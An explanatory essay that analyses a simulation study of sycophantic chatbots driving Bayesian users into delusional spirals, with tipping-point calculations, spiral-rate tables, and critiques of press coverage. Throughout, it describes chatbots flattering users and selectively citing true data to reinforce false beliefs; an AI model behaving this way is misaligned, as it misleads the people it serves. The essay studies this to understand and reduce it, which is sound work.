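Economists have fairly general results on what happens when a person's current belief determines what evidence she sees next. In *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) analyse a decision-maker with two theories who uses Thompson sampling. Each round she draws one theory at random, in proportion to her belief in it, acts as if it were true, and updates on what follows. In their example, a firm has two theories of demand, one of which recommends a high price and the other a low one. The firm sees only how customers respond to the price it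 charges, so a wrong theory can keep producing sales figures that seem to confirm it.

Dai and colleagues model a person who acts on competing theories and updates her beliefs from the results. They don't discuss chatbots, but the simulated conversation has the same structure, with the user's stated opinion as the action and the bot's claim as the result. They find that the outcome depends on which theory the evidence favours, on average, after each action. If each theory gains support when she acts on it, which they call the self-confirming case, she eventually settles on one for good, and which one depends on early chance events. If the evidence favours the same theory whatever she does, she ends up believing that one.

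This gives the same boundary for the conversation as before. The replies favour the truth on average whenever the user voices it, whatever the value of π, but when she voices the falsehood they favour it only if π is above one in six. Above that rate the conversation is self-confirming, and a user who talked for long enough would always become nearly certain of either the truth or the falsehood. Below it she would always arrive at the truth.

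Dai and colleagues also describe a third case, in which each theory loses support whenever the user acts on it and her belief swings back and forth forever. A chatbot that contradicted her often enough would produce this pattern. She would neither learn the truth from the chatbot nor settle into a delusion.

They also report that the classification holds whether the user samples the opinion she voices or follows another decision rule, because it depends on the evidence each action produces and not on how she chooses the action. A user who always voiced the likelier answer would therefore still become certain of one side or the other at any π above one in six. However, her tipping point would be 50% throughout that range, because below it she would voice only the falsehood. At π = 0.3, that is much more dangerous than the 27% tipping point of a user who samples. The split into two camps therefore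 seems fairly robust to the decision rule, though the rule changes how many users end up in each.

### Ten sample conversations

Chandra and colleagues plot ten randomly chosen conversations between a naive user and a bot with π = 0.8. Each conversation lasts 100 rounds and starts with the user 50% confident that H = 1, which is true. Some users rapidly become nearly certain that H = 1, while others move towards near-certainty that it is false. The users all have the same prior and the same rule for updating, they talk to the same kind of bot, and the same fact is true in all ten conversations. Chandra and colleagues attribute the split to the self-reinforcing nature of the bot's replies.

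The tipping point explains why the paths separate so early. At π = 0.8 it lies at 47.5%, just below the starting belief, so the first reply is enough to put a user on one side of it or the other. That reply favours the truth only 52% of the time. If it does, she has about a 23% chance of reaching 99% confidence in the falsehood before reaching 99% confidence in the truth, compared with about 66% if it doesn't.

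## Simulation results for a user who suspects nothing

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each with an undecided naive user at each of the eleven sycophancy rates, and counted the catastrophic spirals.

With an impartial bot, very few users spiral. Some do because long runs of misleading data points sometimes occur, and the bot reports them honestly. The rate is significantly above this baseline at π = 0.1 and at every higher value of π. At π = 1, half of the users spiral.

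"Significantly" has its statistical meaning here. With 10,000 conversations at each setting, a rise from 0.7% to 1% would be too large to attribute to chance. Simulating more conversations can make even a tiny difference significant, so the size of the differences matters more than their significance.

### How fast the rate climbs

Chandra and colleagues present the rates between these extremes as a curve on a chart. Konigsberg puts their figure for π = 0.8 at about 45%. It is also possible to calculate the rates exactly, because the naive user's belief depends only on the balance of claims she has heard. The theory of random walks has a standard formula for the chance that this balance ever reaches twelve on the false side:

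chance = A / (A + B)

A = r₀ + r₀r₁ + r₀r₁r₂ + …

B = 1 + 1/r₋₁ + 1/(r₋₁r₋₂) + …, stopping after twelve terms

For a user who has heard n more claims for the truth than for the falsehood, rₙ is the chance that the next claim favours the falsehood divided by the chance that it favours the truth. With an impartial bot, every rₙ is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. That makes A equal to 2 and B about 257.5, so the chance is 2/259.5, or 0.8%. With a sycophantic bot, rₙ changes with n because the bot's replies depend on the user's belief.

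| Sycophancy rate (π) | Calculated chance of ever reaching 99% confidence in the falsehood |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 3% |
| 0.2 | 9% |
| 0.3 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 0.7 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 44% |
| 1 | 50% |

These figures assume that the conversation can go on forever. Stopping at round 100 lowers them mainly at low rates, where spirals take longest. At π = 0, the chance of a spiral falls from 0.8% to about 0.7%. Konigsberg simulated 5,000 conversations at each rate, stopping after 50 rounds, and still found spirals in 44.5% of them at π = 0.8 and 50.6% at π = 1, both within sampling error of the calculated values.

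The rate of spiraling rises fastest at low levels of sycophancy. A bot that flatters in half its replies produces more than three fifths as many spirals as one that always flatters, and bringing the rate below 10% requires a π of about 0.2. For the 50% to 70% range that Chandra and colleagues cite for leading models, the calculation gives spiraling rates of 31% to 40%. The well-known rate of one half therefore applies to a bot more sycophantic than any of those models.

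Spirals at the bottom of the table also differ in kind from those at the top. At π = 0.1 there is no tipping point, so a user who reaches 99% confidence in something false tends to drift back, though slowly. The count includes everyone who reaches 99%, whether or not they end there. PPC Land, a trade publication for advertisers, misses this distinction when it reports that flattery in one reply out of ten raises the odds that a user "ends a hundred-turn conversation at 99% confidence in something false".

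If a spiral required 99.9% confidence instead of 99%, a user would need a balance of eighteen. With no limit on conversation length, the chance of a spiral at π = 0.1 would fall from about 3% to about 1%, because many users who reach 99% turn back before reaching 99.9%. At π = 0.5 it would stay at 31%, because nearly everyone who reaches 99% goes on to reach 99.9%. Chandra and colleagues report that a stricter threshold lowers the rates without changing how the conditions compare. The calculation gives the same comparison, but nearly all of the lowering occurs where flattery is rare.

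### What "half" refers to

At π = 1 the truth does not affect the replies, so the conversations would go the same way if vaccines were dangerous. Users who start undecided therefore end up on each side equally often, and by round 100 nearly all of them are certain of one side or the other.

The figure of one half therefore comes from the number of possible answers, not from how persuasive the bot is. If the question had ten equally plausible answers and the bot always supported the one the user voiced, the same symmetry would leave nine users in ten certain of something false.

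The early rounds decide most conversations. The opinion a user happens to voice first makes that side the more likely outcome, but about a quarter of users finish on the other side. Once the balance is two in favour of one side, about 90% of users finish there, and at three about 97% do.

The 10,000 simulated users at each rate are copies of one imaginary person, with the same starting belief and the same way of reasoning, and their results differ only by chance. The 50% is the probability that this one person goes wrong under these conditions. It can't be the share of a population that is vulnerable, because the model contains no variation in vulnerability. Some press coverage misses this distinction. In *Pesquisa do MIT explica psicose por inteligência artificial e riscos de chatbots*, an article in the Brazilian newspaper Gazeta do Povo, Mafra (2026) writes that the model points to a difficulty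 the human brain has in neutralising other people's agendas. Chandra and colleagues didn't study brains or people, and their simulated user has none of the weaknesses this claim suggests.

With these parameters, the simulated user needs at least twelve replies to reach 99% confidence in the falsehood, and even at π = 1 only about 9% of users get there in twelve. A claim that chatbots can delude someone in one or two exchanges would need other support.

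### How much the starting belief matters

The United Nations University (UNU) published a more sweeping account. According to UNU's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*, the model proves that the spiral is "structurally guaranteed, regardless of the user's initial skepticism". Neither part is right. Half of undecided users never spiral into the falsehood even when the bot always agrees, and initial skepticism makes an enormous difference. The same formula gives the chance of a catastrophic spiral for users who start elsewhere, again with no limit on length:

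| Starting confidence in the truth | π = 0 | π = 0.5 | π = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.2% | 47% | 74% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 31% | 50% |
| 60% | 0.5% | 18% | 26% |
| 77% | 0.2% | 3.6% | 2.6% |
| 92% | 0.07% | 0.14% | 0.005% |

A user who starts at 60% is in the same position as an undecided user who has already heard one claim in favour of the truth, and starting at 77% is equivalent to having heard three. Both leanings are modest, but someone who puts the odds that vaccines are safe at only about three to one is well protected in this model, even though she still believes everything the bot tells her.

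Surprisingly, the last two rows show that for a user who starts at 77%, a bot that always flatters is slightly safer than one that flatters half the time. For a user who starts at 92%, it is even safer than an impartial bot. This second user nearly always voices the truth, so a flatterer nearly always supports it, whereas an impartial bot can still give her a run of evidence that happens to be misleading. Chandra and colleagues found that the conditions compare in the same way for users who lean towards the truth. That seems right for mild leanings, but it can't hold for every starting belief.

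The same bot is worst for a user who already leans toward the wrong belief, so this result is not a reason to recommend flattery.

### A bot that makes random claims

As π rises, the bot becomes more flattering and also makes up more of what it says. Either change could cause the spirals. To separate the two, Chandra and colleagues used the bot that invents claims at random, also at rate π, and is otherwise impartial.

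A random claim about a data point is false half the time, and a sycophantic claim is false 40% or 60% of the time, depending on which view the user has voiced. The two bots therefore tell similar numbers of falsehoods and differ mainly in whether those falsehoods follow her opinions.

The random bot also produced delusional spirals, but the sycophantic bot produced significantly more at every π above zero. In a calculation for 100 rounds, the rates of delusional spiraling at π = 0.5, 0.8 and 1 are about 5%, 14% and 23% for the random bot, and about 31%, 44% and 50% for the sycophantic bot.

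The contrast between the bots is clearest at π = 1, where neither transmits any information about vaccines. The random bot's claims are in effect coin tosses, which the user mistakes for medical evidence. About 23% of its users become certain of the falsehood at some point, about as many become certain of the truth, and a little over half are never certain of either in the 100 rounds. With the sycophantic bot, almost all users become certain of one or the other. Misplaced trust alone is therefore enough to delude some users, but many more are deluded when the bot's claims depend on their own opinions.

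This supports the claim that sycophancy causes spirals within the model, because the outcome changed when Chandra and colleagues changed one feature of the bot and kept everything else fixed. Nobody can test in the same way whether sycophancy caused Eugene Torres's delusion, because his conversations can't be rerun with a chatbot that makes things up at random.

The comparison also depends on the length of the conversation, because the count includes every user who has ever reached 99% confidence in the falsehood. A balance driven by fair coin tosses will eventually reach any level. After a little over 300 rounds, more than half of the random bot's users would have reached 99% at least once, which is a larger share than the sycophantic bot ever produces. But their beliefs would keep shifting, perhaps to certainty of the truth and back, while the sycophantic bot's users would have settled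 almost permanently on one side. Counting the users who were deluded at round 300 would separate the two bots better than counting those who had ever been deluded.

### A bot that can state only true data

Chandra and colleagues next tested the factual sycophant, which flatters the user but can't lie to her. They intended it to represent a chatbot that looks up and cites documents (retrieval-augmented generation) but is still rewarded in training for winning approval.

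This change should help a great deal, because everything the user now hears is true and most of the data point towards the truth. Over a hundred rounds, the randomness of the data and of her own stated opinions might outweigh any effect of the bot's selection.

Spirals were less frequent overall with a bot limited to true statements than with either of the bots that make things up. But the rate still rose with π, and at π = 0.1 it was already significantly above the impartial baseline. Chandra and colleagues conclude that carefully chosen truths, or "lies by omission", can be enough to support a false belief.

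Selection works because the bot can choose between two data points. Suppose the user says that vaccines are dangerous, so the bot looks for a 0 to report. Each data point has a 60% chance of being a 1, so both are 1s 36% of the time. In the other 64% of cases, the bot has at least one true 0 to report. An impartial bot would report a 0 only 40% of the time.

If she says instead that vaccines are safe, the bot reports a 1 in 84% of cases, compared with 60% for an impartial bot. Sycophancy therefore raises the chance of a report that supports her stated view by 24 percentage points, whichever view it is. The true view still gets support more often, because data points that favor it are more common. When both data points contradict her, the bot has to report one of them.

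Averaged over what she might say, the chance that the next claim favours the truth is 0.6 − 0.24π + 0.48πp, where p is her confidence in the truth. Setting this equal to one half, as for the bot that lies, gives the tipping point:

p* = 0.5 − 0.208/π

The tipping point is above zero only if π is greater than 5/12, or about 42%, whereas a bot that can lie needs to flatter only a little more than one time in six. At π = 0.5 the tipping point is about 8%, so a user must be about 92% convinced of the falsehood before the replies start to push her further into it. At π = 1 the tipping point is 29%.

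With no limit on length, the chance of a catastrophic spiral is about 1.3% at π = 0.1, 6% at π = 0.5, 12% at π = 0.8 and 15% at π = 1. So the restriction prevents about 70% of the spirals at π = 1, and a larger share at π = 0.5. The excess at π = 0.1 is real, but it consists of bad luck that flattery makes slightly more likely. At that rate, even a user who is sure vaccines are dangerous hears a claim that they are safe about 58% of the time.

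With these parameters, the factual bot deludes fewer than a third as many users at π = 1 as the bot that can give false facts. UNU is also wrong, then, to describe a sycophantic selection of true facts as "just as distorting as a false one".

The naive user's mistake is also subtler with this bot. She hears only accurate statements, and she is wrong only about how the bot chose them. If she knew that it always picked the most agreeable true fact, then after voicing the falsehood she would give its agreement a likelihood ratio of 0.84 to 0.64, or about 1.3. She would give its disagreement a ratio of 2.25, as much as two independent data points, because the bot contradicts her only when both data points are against her. The naive user counts each reply as 1.5, so she somewhat overrates agreement and badly underrates disagreement.

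How reassuring the factual bot's results are depends on the number of data points per round, which Chandra and colleagues arbitrarily set at two. With one, the bot would have nothing to choose from and would behave exactly like an impartial bot. With five, it could find a true point in favour of the falsehood 92% of the time, and with ten, more than 99% of the time. The ban on lying would then hardly restrict it, and close to half of undecided users would spiral at π = 1.

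A chatbot with a search engine can choose among far more than ten documents on whether vaccines are dangerous. The protection is therefore probably weaker than in the simulations for questions with a lot of mixed evidence. It should be stronger where there are few relevant facts, or where nearly all of them agree.

### Simulation and proof

Chandra and colleagues gave every step of their model an exact mathematical definition, but their results are counts from computer simulations, not a theorem. Several accounts wrongly describe the work as a proof. The Decoder put "researchers formally prove" in its headline, UNU calls the work a "formal mathematical proof", and Konigsberg, who rebuilt the model, writes that they "prove" the user's vulnerability. PPC Land more accurately calls the work a formal simulation.

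Simulations show that spirals happen, and how often, at the settings tested. This is enough to establish that an ideal Bayesian can spiral, since that takes only one example, but not to support a claim about all settings.

Konigsberg attributes to Chandra and colleagues the claim that spiraling is more probable than the baseline for any π above zero. He restates it as the first step of his own proof that distorted beliefs spread from a user to the people she talks to. Simulations at eleven values of π can't establish what happens at every value in between. The claim is also false without a condition on the starting belief, because a bot that always agrees is less likely than an impartial one to mislead the user who begins at 92%.

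Ghosh and colleagues similarly object that earlier work explains how users move between beliefs with "heuristic arguments and case studies". This gives too little credit to the 10,000 simulated conversations per setting, but the simulations don't by themselves explain where dangerous levels of sycophancy begin. Ghosh and colleagues derive an exact critical level, but only for their own continuous-time model, so it doesn't prove where those levels begin for a user who updates on one claim at a time.

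The naive user's belief is a random walk with known probabilities, so the formula gives her chance of spiraling at any π and any starting belief, without sampling error. Someone could prove the main simulation findings about her with modest effort. The formula doesn't apply to a user who suspects flattery, because she also learns how often the bot flatters from whether it agrees with her or contradicts her. Her belief therefore depends on what she said before each reply as well as on the balance of claims.

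## Simulation results for a user who suspects flattery

To test whether warning people about chatbot flattery would help, Chandra and colleagues simulated an informed user, who knows that the bot may be sycophantic and how it would behave if it were. She doesn't know how often it flatters, so during the conversation she jointly estimates whether vaccines are safe (H) and the bot's sycophancy rate (π).

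### Four levels of reasoning

Chandra and colleagues define what she knows with a hierarchy, in which each agent above the bottom level reasons about the one below it:

| Level | Agent | How it reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Impartial bot | Reports a random true data point without considering the user |
| 1 | Naive user | Reads every reply as if a level-0 bot had sent it |
| 2 | Sycophantic bot | When flattering, picks the reply that would most convince a level-1 user of what she has just said |
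| 3 | Informed user | Reads every reply as if a level-2 bot with an unknown π had sent it |

The informed user's reasoning is structured like models of how people understand language. A listener who hears that some of the guests have left usually concludes that others are still there, because a speaker who knew that everyone had gone would have said so. The informed user reasons in the same way about why the bot chose its reply.

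The hierarchy ends with her, so the bot doesn't account for her suspicion. It flatters her exactly as it would a naive user, and it never disagrees with her just to seem honest. A level-4 bot might use that tactic, and she would be unprepared for it.

At the start, she considers every value of π from 0 to 1 equally likely, so her best guess is 50%. Like the naive user, she is undecided about vaccines.

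### What a reply is worth to her

When a user who knows that π is exactly 0.5 says that vaccines are dangerous, the bot agrees 80% of the time if she is right and 70% if she is wrong. Agreement therefore multiplies her odds of being right by 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14. A contradiction can only be honest, so it still divides her odds by 1.5. She would need 35 agreeing replies in a row to go from even odds to 99% confidence, while a naive user would need 12.

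Knowing the rate also removes the tipping point. Whichever view she voices, the replies move her towards the truth on average, but only about a third as fast (in log odds) as an impartial bot's replies would.

In the simulations, the user has to infer π, the rate at which the bot flatters her, from how often it agrees with her. If the first reply agrees, her estimate of π rises from 50% to about 56%. If it contradicts her, the estimate falls to 33%. Frequent agreement may mean that the bot is flattering her or that she is right. If it agrees with 80% of her statements that vaccines are dangerous, they could be dangerous and π could be 50%, or they could be safe and π could be two thirds. To find out which, she also has to voice the opposite view, which the bot would agree with 70% of the time in the first case and 87% in the second.

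This makes her hard to persuade by flattery. If she says twelve times in a row that vaccines are dangerous and the bot agrees every time, she ends up just under 60% confident that they are, about as confident as the naive user is after a single reply. By then she estimates π at about 85%. The paper's parameters imply that if the bot never contradicts her, her confidence in either view stays below 60%, however long they talk and whatever mixture of opinions she voices. A bot that always flatters therefore can't push any of these users into a catastrophic spiral.

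Contradictions are more dangerous to her. Suppose vaccines are safe, she says so in the first two rounds, and the bot contradicts her each time with an honest but unrepresentative data point. She becomes 69% confident that they are dangerous. She also lowers her estimate of π to 25%, since a flatterer would have agreed with her. If she then says that vaccines are dangerous and the bot flatters her, she multiplies her odds that they are dangerous by 1.27 instead of 1.14, because the earlier contradictions made the bot seem more honest.

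### How often she spirals

Chandra and colleagues found that, on average across all the conversations, the informed user behaves sensibly. Her final estimate of π tends to follow the true value. When π is low, she takes the replies seriously and becomes increasingly confident of the truth, but when π is high, she discounts them and her confidence stays near 50%.

A few informed users still spiral catastrophically, which the averages don't show. PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds* points out that the chart of the informed user's spiral rates has an axis ending at 1.5%, while the naive user's goes up to 60%. At π = 0.5, about 31% of naive users spiral, so suspicion cuts the rate by a factor of at least 20. Yet the informed user's rate is still significantly above her baseline with an impartial bot at every tested value from π = 0.1 to π =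 0.5. Chandra and colleagues stress the result at π = 0.5 because the true value of π there equals her initial best guess.

Her rate of spiraling declines once π reaches 0.6. Chandra and colleagues explain that she quickly notices such heavy flattery and becomes skeptical. This fits with how contradictions affect her, since a bot that flatters in fewer than half of its replies still disagrees with her often enough to seem credible, but she has reason to doubt one that hardly ever disagrees.

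Konigsberg reproduced the decline in a separate simulation, in which suspicion cut the delusion rate at a high level of sycophancy from about 45% to effectively zero. But he claims that any π above zero raises the rate even for informed users. That can't be right at π = 1, where these users never reach 60% confidence in anything.

Chandra and colleagues also gave the informed user the bot that invents claims at random. For most values of π, it misled her significantly less often than the sycophant, so her suspicion doesn't remove the extra harm from flattery. The exception was at π = 0.8 and above. She can check a sycophant's inventions against her own statements because they follow what she says, but random inventions have no such pattern, and at these rates she hears too few honest reports to notice that the others are worthless.

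These results don't fully explain why Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks kept spiraling after they began to suspect flattery, because the informed user is suspicious from the first reply and they were not. In the model, the effect of later suspicion seems to depend on whether the user reconsiders earlier replies. A naive user might reach 99.2% confidence that vaccines are dangerous, then learn about sycophancy and start reasoning like the informed user. If the bot always flatters and she reassesses the whole conversation, her confidence falls below 60%. If she applies her suspicion only to new replies, her confidence stays at about 99% indefinitely, because those replies no longer give her any evidence. A late warning would have to make people reconsider what they already believe, which is difficult.

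The simulated warning is also much more detailed than any real one. The informed user knows exactly how the bot picks its flattering replies and how reliable each data point is, and she reasons perfectly from both. PPC Land contrasts this with Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which became applicable in August 2026 and requires interactive systems to disclose that they are AI, but not that they tend to agree with users. Experiments are needed to determine how real people respond even to explicit warnings.

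### Both remedies at once

With the factual sycophant, which can't make false claims, the informed user spirals less often than a naive user at every value of π. But her rate rises with π and is significantly above baseline from π = 0.2 upwards. She also spirals more often with this bot than with the hallucinating one, although the factual sycophant is much safer for naive users.

Chandra and colleagues suggest that selective truth-telling is harder to detect than invention, and the agreement rates support this. When the user voices the false view, the hallucinating bot's rate of agreement rises from 40% at π = 0 to 100% at π = 1, but the factual bot's rises only to 64%. That doesn't look like constant flattery, because the user would see the same rate if vaccines really were dangerous and the bot flattered her only one time in six.

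A further reason would apply even to a user who already knew the value of π. The table shows how much a reply changes this user's odds. Agreement multiplies her odds in favour of what she said, and contradiction divides them.

| Known π | Hallucinating bot: agreement | Hallucinating bot: contradiction | Factual bot: agreement | Factual bot: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
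| 0.5 | 1.14 | 1.5 | 1.38 | 1.71 |
| 0.8 | 1.05 | 1.5 | 1.34 | 1.96 |
| 1 | 1 | never happens | 1.31 | 2.25 |

At π = 1, the hallucinating bot's replies carry no information, so a user who knows the sycophancy rate stays at 50%. The factual bot's replies still carry some, so the belief of a user who knows its rate keeps changing, and an unlucky run of data can move it far toward the falsehood. If conversations had no length limit, between 0.4% and 1% of these users would become 99% sure of the falsehood at some point. The factual bot would therefore mislead more people than the hallucinating one at π = 1, even if everyone knew the sycophancy rate.

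That accounts for the gap between the two bots when flattery is frequent, but probably not for the rise above baseline. An impartial bot also misleads about 0.8% of the users who know it is impartial. So Chandra and colleagues' explanation still seems necessary. A user who underestimates the factual bot's sycophancy gives too much weight to its agreement and too little to its contradictions, and flattery can then add to her bad luck.

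A user who knows that π = 1 learns more from each of the factual sycophant's replies than from an impartial bot's, on average by between a fifth and a half in log odds. The gain comes from the replies that contradict her, each of which shifts her odds by a factor of 2.25. After a hundred rounds she would typically be almost certain of the truth, whereas with the hallucinating bot she would still be undecided. The spiral rate doesn't capture this difference because it counts only the users who go badly wrong, so a source that teaches nobody anything has a rate of zero. A low rate therefore doesn't show that suspicious users are better off with a chatbot that makes things up.

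### The prosecutor and the judge

Chandra and colleagues compare the informed user to the judge in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. He designs the investigation, choosing whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but he must report the result honestly.

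The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation and convicts only the guilty 30% if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor gets more convictions with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is then exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60. She does this knowing that half of them are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

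The judge reasons correctly, and the prosecutor can't change her average belief. Out of 100 cases, she is 50% sure of guilt in 60 and certain of innocence in the other 40, which averages to the 30% she started with. The prosecutor gains by raising her belief to exactly 50%, the point at which she convicts, in as many cases as possible.

The comparison shows that a person can understand someone's strategy and still be misled by it. It applies only to the informed user, since the naive user doesn't know there is a strategy. Even for the informed user, the match is loose. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge sees which investigation the prosecutor chose, and that the prosecutor can't distort or conceal its result. The informed user doesn't know π, and the hallucinating sycophant distorts results freely. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* describes a closer case, in which a political leader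 sometimes dictates a central bank's report, and a firm must decide how much to invest without knowing whether the leader did so. Even there, the leader has a fixed aim, unlike a sycophant.

The prosecutor's large gain also depends on the judge being willing to convict at 50% certainty. If she demanded 99%, his best investigation would secure 30.3 convictions per 100 defendants, compared with 30 for a perfect one, and she would convict about one innocent defendant in 231. A catastrophic spiral also requires 99% confidence, so a sender has very little to gain from a receiver who knows his strategy.

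### A ceiling on false certainty

A chatbot gets a hundred attempts to mislead the user, while a prosecutor reports only once. Even unlimited attempts would not guarantee that the chatbot eventually succeeds if the user's assumptions about it are correct. This follows from a result that the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939.

Ville's inequality is easiest to understand through gambling. A gambler starts with £1 and plays a fair game, in which each bet leaves her with the same amount on average. She can't go into debt, and she can play for as long as she likes. Her chance of ever reaching £99 is at most 1 in 99, because if it were higher, she could stop at £99 and come out ahead on average.

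The odds that a correctly informed user gives to the falsehood behave like a gambler's money in a fair game. With an impartial bot, 60% of replies favour the truth and divide those odds by 1.5, while 40% favour the falsehood and multiply them by 1.5. On average, each reply multiplies the odds by 0.6/1.5 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) proves the corresponding result for posterior odds in a more general setting. The undecided user starts at odds of 1 to 1, and 99% confidence means 99 to 1, so her chance of ever becoming that sure of something false is at most 1/99, or about 1.01%.

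The actual chance is often lower. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (de la Peña, 2026) gives a formula for the difference, which arises in this model because the odds move in jumps. With an impartial bot, the user's odds jump from 86:1 to 130:1, so she has to reach 130:1, and her chance of that is 1 in 130, or 0.77%. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) treats such overshoot as minor in most applications, but here it lowers the chance by about a quarter.

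The ceiling rises with the user's starting belief in the falsehood. *Derivation of Kerridge's law* (Fowlie, 2021) gives a version of the rule that multiplies the ceiling by the prior odds of the false hypotheses. A user who starts at 60% for the falsehood has a ceiling of about 1.5%, and one who starts at 0.1% has a ceiling of about 0.001%. The rule holds whenever the conversation stops, so the ceiling is the same for a correctly informed user who keeps talking until she hears what she wants to hear.

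For a naive user talking to a sycophant, the game is no longer fair. If the bot always flatters and she is undecided, half of the replies favour the falsehood, and her odds on it grow by an average factor of 1.08 in the first round. The more she believes it, the faster they grow. Her chance of a catastrophic spiral is 50%, about fifty times the ceiling, and all of the excess comes from her wrong assumption about the bot.

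The informed user falls between these cases. She is right about how the bot flatters but uncertain about π, so the ceiling applies to the average over the values of π she initially considered possible. If bots were spread evenly between π = 0 and π = 1, at most 1.01% of undecided informed users would ever reach 99% confidence in the falsehood. The rate may be higher at a single value of π if it is low enough at others to keep the average under the ceiling. The same distinction arises when companies test website changes. Schultzberg and Frånberg (2026), in *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing*, describe a stopping rule that limits false alarms whenever a change has no effect, but limits missed discoveries only on average over the effects the company expected.

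The informed user's results are roughly what this theory predicts. She has almost no chance of spiraling when flattery is constant, but her rate could be a little above 1% at some intermediate level of flattery, which is consistent with the 1.5% axis. The average also describes her risk only if the π values of real chatbots are distributed roughly as her prior assumes. If every chatbot had the π most dangerous to her, she would face the peak rate in every conversation.

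The rates are low partly because the definition of a catastrophic spiral is strict. Someone might well cancel a vaccination appointment at 90% confidence, and if that were the threshold, the ceiling would be 1/9, or about 11%. An undecided user who correctly trusts everything an impartial bot says would have an 8.8% chance of reaching 90% confidence in a falsehood at some point in an unlimited conversation.

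### Does the user deserve to be called ideal?

The paper's title says that chatbots cause delusional spiraling "even in ideal Bayesians". The figure of one half that usually accompanies the title comes from the naive user, who is ideal only in how she updates her beliefs. Being ideal in this sense doesn't make someone immune to manipulation, as the tenant who trusted her agreeable friend shows. Readers can easily take "ideal" to mean more, as in UNU's description of the ideal Bayesian as someone who, "by definition, should be immune to manipulation".

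Chandra and colleagues' title is accurate on a purely subjective view of probability, which has a respectable tradition behind it. On that view, a person is rational if her beliefs are consistent and she updates them properly, whatever her starting beliefs. A user who has never heard of sycophancy may also have no more reason to suspect a chatbot of it than to suspect a calculator.

The naive user rules out flattery completely, and many Bayesians advise against ruling out anything that could conceivably be true. The statistician Dennis Lindley called this advice Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that they might be mistaken.

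A very small doubt about the bot would greatly change her beliefs. Suppose she thinks there is a 99% chance that the bot is impartial and a 1% chance that it always flatters. She says repeatedly that vaccines are dangerous, and it agrees every time. Her confidence that they are dangerous rises to 81% after five replies, then falls to 55% after twelve, because unbroken agreement is much more likely from a flatterer. A user with no doubt would be at 99.2% by then. A bot that flattered only half the time would be harder to detect, so this much doubt wouldn't always protect her.

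The word "ideal" fits the informed user much better, but her results support a much weaker conclusion. A reasoner with a nearly correct picture of the bot can still become certain of a falsehood, and at some levels of flattery this is more likely than with an impartial bot, but it happens in at most about one conversation in seventy. Chandra and colleagues write that she remains vulnerable "despite having full knowledge of the chatbot's strategy", which slightly overstates what she knows, because she has to estimate π. If she also knew π, the ceiling of 1.01% would apply at every value, and an impartial bot produces 0.77% by bad luck alone, so flattery could do almost no additional harm.

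### Small rates among many users

Chandra and colleagues give two reasons why even a small risk to the informed user matters. One is the number of people who use chatbots. They quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". If a billion people had a conversation like the simulated one, and flattery raised the rate of catastrophic spirals by 0.1 percentage points, a million more of them would become certain of something false.

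The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on the rate used. By the same reasoning, an impartial chatbot would mislead about seven million undecided people in a billion over a hundred rounds, and only the excess over that baseline is due to sycophancy. The calculation also assumes that everyone starts undecided. If people initially give an idea one chance in a thousand of being true, such as the idea that they live in a false universe, at most about 10,000 in a billion correctly informed users would be misled, with or without flattery. But people discuss many questions with chatbots over the years, and each one is another chance to go wrong.

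The other reply in "Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians" is that real people are unlikely to do better than an ideal reasoner. This argument is fairly persuasive when applied to the informed user. Few people could infer a chatbot's sycophancy rate from its pattern of agreement while also working out whether vaccines are safe, and those who couldn't would presumably be misled more often than the informed user is.

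Real people can easily do better than the naive user, so her results don't set a limit on theirs. Unlike her, they can suspect that the chatbot is saying something only to please them. How closely real users resemble her depends mostly on how much they trust what the chatbot tells them.

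## Other mathematical models of the same feedback loop

Chandra and colleagues' sycophant always picks the most supportive claim available, has a fixed sycophancy rate, and talks to a single user who forgets nothing. Other researchers' models of the feedback loop drop one or more of these assumptions, which makes it possible to check how much of the result depends on them.

### A bot that samples from the user's hypothesis

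The milder bot in Batista and Griffiths' model replies with an example drawn as if the user's stated hypothesis were true. If each example is as reliable as a data point in the original simulations, a user who says that vaccines are dangerous hears an alarming claim 60% of the time, whereas the original sycophant would give her one every time.

Their proof that average belief doesn't move is short. Let p(h) be the user's belief in a hypothesis h, and p(d | h) the probability of an example d if h is true. Averaged over everything she might say and hear, her new belief in h is

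Σ [p(d | h) × p(h) / P(d)] × Q(d), summed over every possible d

The part in brackets is Bayes' rule, where P(d) is the probability she assigned to hearing d before she heard it. Q(d) is the probability that the bot gives her d. P(d) is the average of the probability of d under each hypothesis, weighted by her belief in that hypothesis. Q(d) is the same average, because she voices each hypothesis in proportion to her belief in it and the bot then draws an example from the one she voiced. So P(d) and Q(d) cancel, and the remaining terms sum to p(h).

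The proof holds only if the user samples what she says from her beliefs. If a user who is 60% confident of danger always voiced that view, she would hear an alarming claim 60% of the time instead of 52%, and her average belief would rise to 61.5%.

Batista and Griffiths' argument that each individual nevertheless becomes certain is less careful, because it treats all the examples as coming from one hypothesis, although the user may state a different one each round. The conclusion still holds because any sequence of replies is exactly as probable as if someone had picked one hypothesis at random at the start, weighted by the user's initial beliefs, and drawn every reply from it. A user who starts out 60% confident that vaccines are dangerous therefore has a 60% chance of hearing the replies an honest bot would give if they were, and those replies would eventually convince her. With the bot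 that always picks the most supportive claim, the same user becomes convinced of the danger about 74% of the time.

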